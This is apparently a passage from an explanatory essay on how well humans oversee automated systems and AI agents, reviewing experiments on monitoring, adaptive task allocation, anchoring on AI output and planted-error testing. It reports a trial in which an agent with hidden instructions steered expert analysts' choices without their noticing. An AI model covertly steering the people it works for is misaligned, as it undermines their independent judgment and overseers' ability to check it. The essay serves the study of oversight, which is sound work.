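Fewer than 20 certified controllers worked with simulated traffic in an active role and a monitoring role. In the active role, they looked for pairs of aircraft that were going to come too close and gave instructions to separate them. In the monitoring role, they only clicked a button when they noticed such a conflict. Each controller performed both roles in moderate traffic, averaging 11 aircraft, and in heavy traffic, averaging 17. The experimenters rotated the routes and call signs to reuse the same traffic without the controllers recognizing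 it.

*Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), an unsigned summary of the experiment, gives the results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Conflicts missed | 65% in heavy traffic and 15% in moderate traffic, with no significant difference between roles |
| Average warning before a conflict | 251 seconds when controlling, 197 seconds when monitoring |
| Cost of monitoring in heavy traffic | Detection almost two minutes later |
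| Cost of monitoring in moderate traffic | None |
| Aircraft altitudes recalled | 17% when controlling, 6% when monitoring, a marginal difference |

Active control gave people more time, but it did not reliably reduce the number of conflicts they missed. Two minutes is a large safety margin for two aircraft on converging paths, but early notice that an agent is about to run a deletion command helps only if the overseer can act before the command runs.

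The timing averages may include only the conflicts that controllers caught, in which case the heavy-traffic average is based on about a third of the conflicts in that condition. The controllers were watching aircraft flown by other people, so the experiment provides little evidence about how trust in a reliable machine affects checking. They were also new to airspace without fixed routes, and practice might shrink the gap.

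Workload did not differ between the roles, although active controllers had to resolve the conflicts as well as find them. So a manager who moves someone from doing a task to watching it can't assume that the person will have attention to spare.

### Handing the task back for a while

An overseer who can't keep part of the work all the time could take it back at intervals. This can be done through adaptive task allocation, which moves a task between person and machine during work. It's similar to Bainbridge's suggestion that operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift.

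Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether this helps people notice failures. Participants flew a simulation for three 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while automation monitored the engine instruments. They also had to catch the automation's failures.

In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for 10 minutes, regardless of their performance. Members of a second group took it over only if their own monitoring had fallen short of a set standard. The control groups' engine task stayed automated throughout.

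Every group detected few failures during the first 40 minutes with automation. After the 10 minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures once the automation resumed. Of the experiments on sharing work, this one is the most relevant to oversight because it measured whether people caught a machine's errors while it was doing the job.

The result doesn't show why detection improved. Doing the task may have reminded participants what a healthy engine looks like. But it also gave them a break from a long watch, and in Mackworth's experiments a break alone restored detection. A group that spent the same 10 minutes on an unrelated manual task would separate the two explanations. Some of the second group's improvement could also be chance, since people selected for a poor score tend to score closer to their average next time. That doesn't apply to the first group,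 who all took over the task regardless of their scores.

Anyone setting up such a scheme has to settle four things:

1. *What triggers the handover.* A clock or a model of how attention declines can trigger it for everybody. The alternative is to measure the individual. Lagu, in *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, compared triggers based on performance with triggers based on heart rate. Designers can also aim to keep workload within a suitable band, as *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes, and act when people have too little to do as well as too much.
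2. *What goes back to the person.* It may be the whole task or part of it, such as the choosing without the acting. Parasuraman and his colleagues returned the whole engine task.
3. *How long the person keeps it.* In their experiment it was 10 minutes out of 90. The same proportion of an eight-hour day would be about 53 minutes.
4. *When the automation resumes.* A fixed time is simple, but the person shouldn't have to hand over in the middle of a fault.

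The performance trigger is harder to use outside a laboratory. The experimenters could count misses because they had arranged the automation's failures. An employer doesn't know which errors an overseer has missed unless somebody has put known errors into the work or rechecked it. A time-based trigger doesn't require this information, and it also worked in the experiment.

The speed of AI agents raises a further difficulty. If an agent does in 10 minutes what takes a person an eight-hour day, a person who takes over for 10 minutes does about a fiftieth of what the agent would have done. That may be enough to refresh their idea of what correct work looks like, but they won't learn much about the current state of everything the agent has worked on.

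### The cost of automating more

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments comparing different levels of automation. They expected more automation to help more while it worked and hurt more when it failed. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

Few of the experiments had reported how large their effects were, so the researchers worked with rank orders. They ranked the levels in each experiment by automation and by performance, treating two levels as tied if they didn't differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which without ties is

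τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of levels in which the more automated level did better, and D is the number in which it did worse. Three levels make three pairs, so if performance fell at each step, all three count toward D and τ is −1. If one pair went the other way, τ is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
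| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the expected trade-off. Each increase in automation tended to bring some additional risk, with no sign of a safe middle level. The researchers then separately analyzed six experiments in which automation went from analyzing information to choosing an action. In those, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, far stronger than the average. They advised that people should keep some part in choosing and acting where it matters that they can take over.

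For an AI agent, this would mean letting it search and summarize freely while the overseer makes some of the decisions. The advice is reasonable, but the −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown.

The method has other limits. A small experiment can miss a real effect, which the ranking would count as a tie. A tiny but statistically significant difference counts as much as a huge one. The figure for breakdowns concerns people resuming a task after the automation had stopped completely. The analysis has no separate figure for error detection because it combined failures to notice the automation's errors with questionnaires and other tests in its measure of situation awareness.

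### Whether the cost appears in real control rooms

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology study operators in nuclear control-room simulators, and they doubt that the trade-off applies there. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise.

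The results from these four experiments are mixed. Commercial pilots performed better with more automation while the automation worked. For air traffic controllers, the level of automation had no reliable effect on any measure. Only the study of controllers measured how well people took over after a breakdown, and it found no significant decline with more automation. These results are too few to show that professionals avoid the trade-off, but they mean the evidence for it comes mainly from novices doing simple tasks.

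*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) also presents Jamieson and Skraaning's reanalysis of older simulator studies. In one, automation took a nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when crews had lost track of the plant and marked 17 of 144 cases as probable. After experts examined those 17, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. Automation was high throughout, so the study can't show what effect less automation would have had.

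In another study, automating the operating procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on how participants handled failures. Most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone instead of in crews.

The most important test used licensed crews in a full simulator. The crews carried out written procedures either manually or with help from a computer system at one of three levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported that crews handled failures about equally well at every level. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

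Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five objections. The most important for AI oversight is that a valve in the plant failed to close while the computer system kept working correctly. A working system may well make a plant fault easier to manage, but the crews never had to notice that the system itself was wrong, as an overseer of AI must.

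They also objected to the test of situation awareness, in which operators judged how important various plant measurements were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it's open. Their third objection was that the study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare gains in normal work with losses during failures.

Their fourth point was that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. A simple calculation supports this. If each of eight crews works under two conditions, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when the average difference is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. Many differences that would matter in a control room are smaller than that.

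Finally, the operators' ratings fitted the trade-off, with more out-of-the-loop difficulty and poorer cooperation with the automation reported as its level rose. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because measured performance hadn't changed. Wickens and colleagues thought experienced operators' opinions deserved more weight. The ratings aren't conclusive, since people may dislike a system that doesn't harm their work, but with so few crews they are a reason not to treat the lack of a measured effect as proof of safety.

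Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether the effect extends to complex workplaces. Balfe and colleagues add to the doubt in *Impact of Automation*. They found that workload in a complex control task fell as automation rose, during both disruption and normal running, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. They also thought a middle level could give much of the benefit at lower cost.

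Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly that levels of automation are hard to identify in real work. They tried to rank six control-room scenarios by how much the automation did, using counts and durations of its activity, and found that they could justify almost any ranking. Several airlines ran into a similar problem after writing policies around a fixed scale of levels. They dropped the scale because pilots select the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions independently.

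This is a good reason to avoid instructions such as "use medium automation". A designer can still ask which decisions the overseer will make and what the overseer must examine to make them.

### Planning and working with an AI agent

Developers have begun to build agents that share work in this way. In joint planning, the user and the agent agree on the steps before the agent starts. In shared execution, they divide the steps, or the user intervenes while the agent works. Joint planning lets the overseer help choose what to do, and shared execution also lets them do some of the work.

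In Magentic-UI, a research prototype that Microsoft released in 2025, the agent drafts a plan that the user can edit. While the agent works in a web browser, the user can interrupt it or take control of the browser, and the agent asks for approval before certain risky actions. Cocoa, a system for scientific research, puts the plan in a document where the user can rewrite steps and assign each one to themselves or to the agent.

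Neither project measured how many of the agent's errors people caught. Microsoft tested Magentic-UI on a set of general questions, with a second AI system simulating the user in place of a person. Completion rose from about 30% to 52% when the simulated user had additional information about the task. Cocoa's developers compared it with a chat interface in a laboratory study of 16 researchers, who found Cocoa easier to steer and no harder to use.

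A 2025 experiment by Gaole He and two colleagues came closer. They had 248 people use an AI agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. The researchers varied whether users took part in the planning and in the execution, and measured trust and the quality of the result.

Users and agents performed well together when the plan was good and users were involved as needed in carrying it out. However, users readily trusted plans that were plausible but wrong. This study bears on error detection more than the other two projects do, because a faulty plan gives the user a chance to catch an error. But whether a task ends well also depends on how good the agent was to begin with, and a user can spoil a correct plan as well as repair a bad one. Measuring how often users catch faulty plans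 (the hit rate) and how often they object to correct ones (the false-alarm rate) would separate these effects.

None of this shows that joint planning makes people better at catching errors. Users turn down plans far more often than single commands, but they may do so because they have changed their minds about what they want. Working on a plan may also make people less critical of it. Endsley and Kaber found that joint option generation did worse than either party alone, which is a reason to test whether joint planning helps rather than assume it does.

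Alexey Grigorev's lost database shows a further limit of giving the overseer part of the work. He had helped plan the cleanup by setting its terms, and had done some of the work by copying over the old files himself, but neither task required him to find out what the "destroy" command would delete.

### Whether sharing the work costs independence

A principled objection to all of this is that someone who helps to make a thing may be a poor judge of it, for the same reason that writers overlook their own typing errors. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, 2026) draws a distinction that helps state this objection precisely, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) explains that distinction.

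A person's role is *constitutive* if the process can't produce its output without them. For example, a loan officer has a constitutive role if the system issues no decision until they enter a risk score. The role is *corrective* if the process would run without the person, but they can stop, change or override its output. An auditor who reviews the system's decisions and can reverse them has a corrective role. Baum and Laux count only corrective roles as human oversight in the full sense. On their account, a person who must approve every output is a gate in the process, and provides no oversight if approval is routine.

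An overseer who keeps part of the work may become a component of the process being overseen. Somebody else would then have to check the whole process, including the overseer's part. For example, if a loan officer supplies a risk score that causes the system to make an error, the officer has an interest in finding nothing wrong.

But the same person can have different roles at different steps. The officer might score every tenth application, which is a constitutive role, and review the system's scores for the other nine, which is a corrective one. Practice at scoring may improve the review. The engine-monitoring experiment also combined the two roles. Participants did the task for 10 minutes and then watched a machine run without them, and their detection improved.

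Baum and Laux also separate a person's place in the process from the independence of their thinking. A person and a system are *complementary* when each forms a judgment independently, and *hybrid* when the system's way of presenting the problem forms part of the person's judgment. An auditor outside the process who reads only the agent's own summary of what it did can be hybrid, while a person inside the process can be complementary if they work from the original records.

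The objection is therefore strongest against joint planning. A user who edits an agent's draft starts from the agent's list of steps and its description of the situation. If the draft leaves out a necessary backup, the user may polish the remaining steps without noticing that it is missing. This risk is lower when the overseer keeps a piece of the work that relies on separate information. In the storage example, the overseer could ask each department which files it still needs, without first looking at the agent's list of files to delete. Any file on both lists is a disagreement to resolve before deletion.

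When the stakes are high, an organization could use two people, one who works with the agent and one who reviews the result from outside. Cockpits use a version of this, although both pilots share responsibility for the flight. Using two people costs more, and it puts the outside reviewer in the passive role that sharing the work was supposed to avoid.

Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors in such a corrective role for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, and had at least five to assess each week. They found the work repetitive, had little contact with the students, and couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference. The researchers changed the interface partway through. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the task more stimulating, and a feature for sharing cases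 with other tutors was popular, but the tutors remained unsure of their impact.

The study was small and didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors found, so it can't show that their independence did more harm than good. Faas and colleagues attribute the lasting problem to the lack of a connection between the tutors' corrections and the assistant's later behavior, which no change to the interface could provide. The lecturer had withheld most of the feedback from the assistant until its quality was clear. A tutor who answered some of the students' questions directly would have seen within minutes whether an explanation worked.

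## The case for judging before seeing the AI's output

A user who edits an agent's draft plan starts from the agent's interpretation of the task. To prevent this, an overseer can commit to an answer, or at least a prediction, before seeing the AI's output, and then compare the two. For example, a radiologist would record what they see in a scan before revealing the software's findings.

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for interface steps that make people think before they can accept AI advice. One such step has people record their own answer first. Others make people wait for the advice or ask for it.

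### How an earlier answer could help

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, in which people's judgments tend to stay close to the first number or proposal they see. People adjust it a little or argue over details, but seldom start again from the evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) counts anchoring among the biases that weaken oversight of agents, because people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

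Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from being misled by the information they're shown. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, anchored on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it. In another study, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, and the six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used the tool. But six is a small group, and if the researchers picked them by their unaided scores, chance alone would produce some decline.

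Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's output may also make errors easier to notice. A reviewer who has written "1,200 records" and then reads "1,950 records" has a definite disagreement to explain, whereas a reviewer with no earlier answer has only a vague impression of whether the output looks wrong.

But a disagreement doesn't show whether the AI or the overseer is wrong. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong. An overseer answers all of them first, is right 90% of the time, and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. The overseer disagrees with 18 of the AI's errors and 98 of its correct answers, the same counts as for the fresh overseer in the signal detection example. The AI is therefore wrong in only 18 of the 116 disagreements, or about 16%. Always deferring to the AI would fix none of its errors, while always overriding it would fix 18 and introduce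 98. Judging first helps only if the overseer goes back to the evidence and settles most of the disagreements correctly.

The calculation also assumes that different questions are hard for the overseer and the AI. If the overseer is right on only half of the questions the AI gets wrong, the overseer catches 10 errors instead of 18.

### Predicting the right output and predicting the AI's output

"Predict what the AI will do" can mean two tasks. An overseer can predict the correct output, which requires working on the problem and gives an independent check, or predict what this particular AI will output, which requires familiarity with that AI.

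Predicting what an AI will do and judging what it should do give different answers when the AI makes errors. Suppose a translator knows that a system always renders a certain legal term wrongly. Asked what the system will write, the translator correctly predicts the wrong term, so the error comes as no surprise. A person who has seen the same mistake fifty times may accept it as how the system works and stop objecting. In a cockpit, the two answers usually match because the crew has told the autopilot what it should do next.

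Knowing an AI's habits still helps an overseer know where to look for errors. The safest arrangement is for the overseer to write down both what the AI should do and what they expect it to do. Wherever the two differ, the overseer has predicted an error and can change the instructions or plan a check before the AI starts.

Researchers in explainable AI, who design systems that give reasons for their output, have tested people by showing them an AI's explanations and asking them to predict its output. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) discusses earlier work which found that such tests can give different results from tests in which people make real decisions with the AI's help. This is probably because predicting the AI's output forces people to attend to the AI, while people with a decision to make concentrate on the decision. A good score on the prediction test therefore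 shows that someone understands the AI when made to think about it, but not that they would catch its errors when using it to make real decisions.

The evidence on the first task is more direct, but there isn't much of it. Two experiments, one with members of the public and one with radiologists, measured what people did when the AI was wrong.

### Writing down a change before opening it

Software review shows how the method could work with an agent. Suppose a company asks a programming agent to stop sending its newsletter to customers who have closed their accounts. The agent finishes and asks a reviewer to approve the change. Before opening it, the reviewer does the following:

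1. They read the original request, and avoid the agent's summary of what it did.
2. They look up the facts in a separate source. The customer database shows 40,000 customers, of whom 1,200 have closed their accounts and still receive the newsletter.
3. They write down which files and records the change should touch, and which it should leave alone.
4. They open the change and list every difference from what they wrote.
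5. They settle each difference from the code or the data before reading the agent's explanation.

The comparison might look like this:

| | Reviewer's list | Agent's change | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Account-closing code, newsletter code, tests for both | Account-closing code and its test, shared customer-lookup code | Read the lookup code first, and find out why the newsletter code is unchanged |
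| Records | 1,200 closed accounts | 1,950 accounts | List the extra 750 |
| Left alone | Billing and login | Login relies on the lookup code | Test login |

The extra 750 customers had paused their accounts, but the agent had treated every inactive account as closed. A reviewer who opened the change first would have read that the agent had updated "1,950 inactive accounts" and would have had no number to compare that with.

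Suppose the reviewer had instead predicted what the agent would do. They know from experience that it often edits the shared lookup code, so they write down that it will do so again. The edit appears as expected, and they move on without testing login.

The list helps catch changes to the wrong files, but not mistakes inside files the reviewer expected to change. To catch some of those mistakes, the reviewer can also predict behavior, for example that a customer who starts to close an account and then cancels should still get the newsletter. Each prediction can catch only mistakes that affect the behavior it describes.

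The experiments that compared answering first with seeing the AI first used much smaller tasks, which people could answer completely in seconds or minutes.

### Meals with a wrong suggestion

Buçinca and colleagues recruited people on Amazon's online labor market and analyzed results from 199 of them. For each pictured meal, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI helped, but the researchers made it misidentify the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

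Some participants worked without AI. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation, sometimes with its confidence level. The rest used one of three cognitive forcing designs. In "update", they answered first and could revise after seeing the suggestion. In "wait", they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In "on demand", they had to click to see it. Only "update" required an answer first, but the main results pool all three designs.

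| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers with only a small change to the interface. But people with no AI did far better on the same meals, so the forcing designs undid less than half of the harm caused by the wrong suggestions. Across all meals, forcing made no significant difference.

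The pooled figures don't show how well "update" worked by itself. The researchers found no significant differences among the three designs, which might work equally well, or the groups might have been too small to show a difference. If people in the "update" group did no better than those in the other two, many must have had the right answer and then given it up, because before they saw any suggestion they were doing the same task as the people with no AI, who got about half of these meals right.

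The researchers also tested whether forcing helped some people more than others, dividing participants at the median by "need for cognition", a personality measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The groups differed more on the complete answer, which also required the best replacement. The high group improved from 2% to 11%, while the low group's rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think hard. For oversight, the first comparison matters more because it measures whether people catch the AI's error, and both groups gained almost equally there.

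Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. The high group, which gained most from these designs, trusted and preferred them less than the immediate suggestion, while the low group's ratings hardly differed. Across all the designs, participants handled wrong suggestions best with the ones they trusted and preferred least. An employer who chose an oversight tool based on which one users liked could easily pick the worst one for catching errors.

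The AI in this study was also wrong a quarter of the time, which is more often than most systems that need oversight. Participants saw a wrong suggestion every few minutes. If errors were rarer, the prevalence effect would make people more likely to miss them. Requiring people to answer before seeing the AI's output might help more with a more accurate AI, because they would otherwise stop thinking altogether, or it might help less, because they would learn that their first answer seldom matters.

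### Radiologists who answered first

Other results with members of the public are mixed. Ben Green and Yiling Chen published an experiment in 2019 in which people made predictions, such as whether a borrower would default, with an algorithm's help. Buçinca and colleagues cite it as evidence that people decide better if they see the recommendation after making their own decision. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) calls the same gain marginal. Fogliato and two other colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2021 and detected neither anchoring nor any difference in performance.

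Their 2022 experiment tested 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present, making 1,320 judgments. An AI tool put a red triangle next to the findings it considered present. Eleven radiologists saw the triangles from the start. The other eight recorded their diagnoses first, then revealed the triangles and could revise. The researchers took the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the correct answer, and chose many X-rays on which those radiologists had disagreed.

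The radiologists who saw the AI's output first anchored on it. They reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, so the researchers could also compare findings just above and just below that threshold, where the X-rays should look much alike. In that comparison, a flag raised the chance of a positive diagnosis by 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI's output first and by 11 points for those who answered first.

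The effect nearly vanished for findings that need immediate care, where the two groups reported 67% and 65% of flagged findings, compared with 76% and 65% for less urgent ones. The radiologists may have checked for dangerous conditions regardless of what the screen showed. If so, answering before seeing the AI's output makes the least difference when experts are already careful.

For error detection, the most useful figures cover the findings on which experts usually agree, because there the correct answers are most reliable:

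| | Saw the AI first | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Answering first helped by four points when the AI was wrong. With so few radiologists, the standard errors on those two figures are 2 and 4 points, so the difference is smaller than its margin of uncertainty. The effect is in the same direction as in the meal experiment, but it would be weak evidence by itself.

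Answering first also came with a loss of two points when the AI was right, which it was about 94% of the time over the whole experiment. If that rate also held for these findings, answering first would lead people to correct about 0.2 more of the AI's errors per 100 findings and wrongly overrule about 1.9 more of its correct answers. On these figures, the method is worth using only if accepting an error from the AI is at least about eight times as harmful as wrongly overruling it. That may well be true of a missed tumor or a deleted database, but probably not of a typing error in a report.

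The second row also shows that the radiologists' mistakes overlapped with the AI's. Those who answered first hardly changed their answers afterwards, so their scores come close to unaided judgment. They were right on 94% of the findings the AI got right, but on only 66% of those it got wrong. The AI tended to fail on X-rays that people also found hard, which are the cases where an overseer's independent answer is least reliable.

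The way the radiologists handled disagreements is more troubling for the theory. Those who answered before seeing the AI's output revised 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those the AI disagreed with. They often spent little time on the AI's output, and they were less inclined to ask for help than those who saw it first. When radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had answered first wanted a colleague's opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% for those who saw the AI's output first. For urgent findings, the figures were 9% and 22%. A few individuals who never asked for second opinions could account for part of this gap.

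Answering before seeing the AI's output is supposed to make a mismatch stand out. These radiologists could see every mismatch, but mostly did not reconsider their diagnoses. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that revisiting a finished diagnosis takes effort and that people dislike reversing their decisions. These radiologists resemble the overseer in the example of 1,000 questions who always insists on their own answer.

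The setting may have encouraged this, since the radiologists had only one image per dog and no medical history, and their answers didn't affect any real animal's treatment. An interface could also require radiologists to examine disagreements more closely. Fogliato and colleagues propose that radiologists who disagree with a confident AI on an urgent finding should write down their reasons, or that a second radiologist should look.

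### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The AI in both experiments gave short suggestions. An agent based on a language model can also argue for its suggestions during an hour of shared work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial, published in October, that tested whether experts who work with such an agent still make the decisions that matter.

In the trial described in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each worked with Claude Code for about an hour on data from a fictional farming cooperative that paid for an advisory service for its members. Each analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it.

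The work involved five decisions, and Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the two options for each:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between them | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
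| How to weight farms | Equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to switch if the data clearly favored the other option. The analysts didn't know about the instructions, and none of them guessed.

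On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The effect of the coin flip was 72 percentage points, the difference between choosing an option 86% of the time when the agent favored it and 14% when the agent favored the other. On the simplest reading, the coin flip determined 72% of these decisions. In the other 28%, analysts chose what they would have chosen anyway, and half of those choices happened to match the agent's side, adding the 14% that brings the total to 86%.

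The final recommendation was harder to move. The agent's lean on that decision shifted it by 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But the four earlier leans together predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. The finding does make sense, because whoever chooses how to measure and compare the farms largely determines the result.

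Analysts who had already taken a side switched to the agent's side 60% of the time when it disagreed with them, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade report on the trial. Disagreement raised the chance of switching by 53 percentage points, so they switched only about 7% of the time when the agent agreed with them.

This result bears most closely on answering first, but it probably rests on few cases. The 50 analysts made 200 of these decisions in total. The agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of them, so the analyst went first in at most 46. The coin would have set the agent against the analyst in about half of those.

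Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, some almost word for word. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all, and 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, notes that research experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference.

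### Deference without a mistake

Both options in each decision were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent made no error. It is reasonable for an analyst without a strong opinion to accept a sound argument from a capable colleague. The 86% therefore measures deference rather than missed errors, and the trial can't show how often these analysts would have accepted a wrong method.

The agent also seems to have improved the work. 凤凰网 reports serious flaws in method or code in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. It gives median times of 65 minutes with the agent and 90 minutes without. All 50 analysts in the trial used the agent, so the unaided analyses came from outside the randomized comparison, and the two sets may differ in other ways. Even so, the difference is large enough that it is hard to argue that experts should ignore the agent.

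Deference still matters for oversight. An analyst's signature on a report is supposed to mean that the analyst, and not only the AI, has considered the question, but in 39% of the decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The problem grows when many people use the same model. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten teams could therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

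The trial has several limitations. The researchers told the agent to advocate, and an ordinary agent might present both sides more often. They used one task with artificial data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had two years of experience in analysis or less. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which casts more doubt on the borderline results than on the 72-point effect, which is large enough that the delay matters little.

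The researchers also did not test answering first as a method, since they never assigned some analysts to write down a choice before the agent spoke. The analysts who answered first did so voluntarily, in conversation.

### Whether a commitment survives an argument

The radiologists changed their answers in about 5% of disagreements, and the analysts in 60%. Several differences could explain the gap. The radiologists had entered a formal diagnosis, while the analysts had only said what they thought. The radiologists were also working in their own specialty, and their AI gave a triangle and a percentage, while the analysts' agent gave reasons.

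The last difference is the most worrying for oversight of language models. If reasons caused most of the switching, an overseer who writes down an answer may still abandon it as soon as the agent starts to explain. The meal experiment fits this account, because the AI there explained its suggestions, and people who went through the forcing steps still followed nearly half of its wrong ones. Researchers could test this directly by having all the overseers record an answer, then showing half of them the agent's bare output and the other half the output with its reasons. They would need to include cases where the agent is wrong, to distinguish harmful switches from sensible ones.

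Until someone runs that trial, overseers can take some precautions. They can write down their reasons along with their answer, so that they have something to weigh the agent's argument against. They can use the data to settle disagreements before reading the agent's explanation, as in the newsletter example. They can also ask for the case against the agent's choice. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and they suggest that agents should present the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. Turner thinks users can already get much of this by asking for it in the standing instructions that a programming agent reads before it starts work.

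### What answering first costs

Recording a diagnosis first did not noticeably slow the radiologists. The two groups' median times per image were 139 and 152 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A radiologist has to examine the X-ray either way, so recording a diagnosis first adds little work. It adds much more when the AI is meant to spare people the work, because an overseer who solves the whole problem independently duplicates what the AI did, and the employer pays for both.

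People also dislike the method. The radiologists who answered first found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% for the others. They also rated it lower for making them faster, at 2.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.2. This is understandable, because the advice came after they had finished and could only confirm their answer or make them reconsider it. Dislike becomes a safety problem if it leads people to answer without thinking. The radiologists' form asked how likely each finding was and started every answer at 0%, and about three quarters of the answers stayed there. Most of the findings were absent, but nobody can tell whether a radiologist decided on 0% or skipped the question. A form should therefore start blank and ask for something that takes a little thought to fill in.

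Buçinca and colleagues suggest limiting these drawbacks by using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Suppose a reviewer handles 40 changes a day and needs five minutes to write down what each should touch. That takes three hours and 20 minutes for all 40, but only 20 minutes for four. Choosing the four is difficult. If they are the changes the AI is least certain about, its confident errors get no extra scrutiny. Random selection covers only about a tenth of the errors.

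Some tasks are too large for an overseer to answer first. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce long text and code faster than anyone can review it, and that this output often has no single correct answer. An overseer can't write a 5,000-line program just to check one, but can still commit beforehand to parts of the answer, such as which files should change, what the total should be, what three particular customers should see afterwards, or which of two methods suits the question. Each part works as a check only if the overseer takes it from the request or the original data. Mitchell and colleagues also note that experienced developers often trust an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, but a prediction copied from that plan only predicts the AI's output and doesn't independently check it.

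Breaking up the task in this way takes skill and slows people down. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) reports on 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an agent to complete a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often divided the problem into parts and examined the agent's output, and they completed less. An employer who counted only finished tasks would therefore have tended to rank the experts below people who were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may simply have delegated more.

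## The case for testing overseers with planted errors

An employer can easily count the tasks overseers finish, but not the errors they miss. Planting errors makes some of those misses countable. If someone deliberately submits a change that breaks the billing code and the overseer approves it, the employer knows the overseer missed an error.

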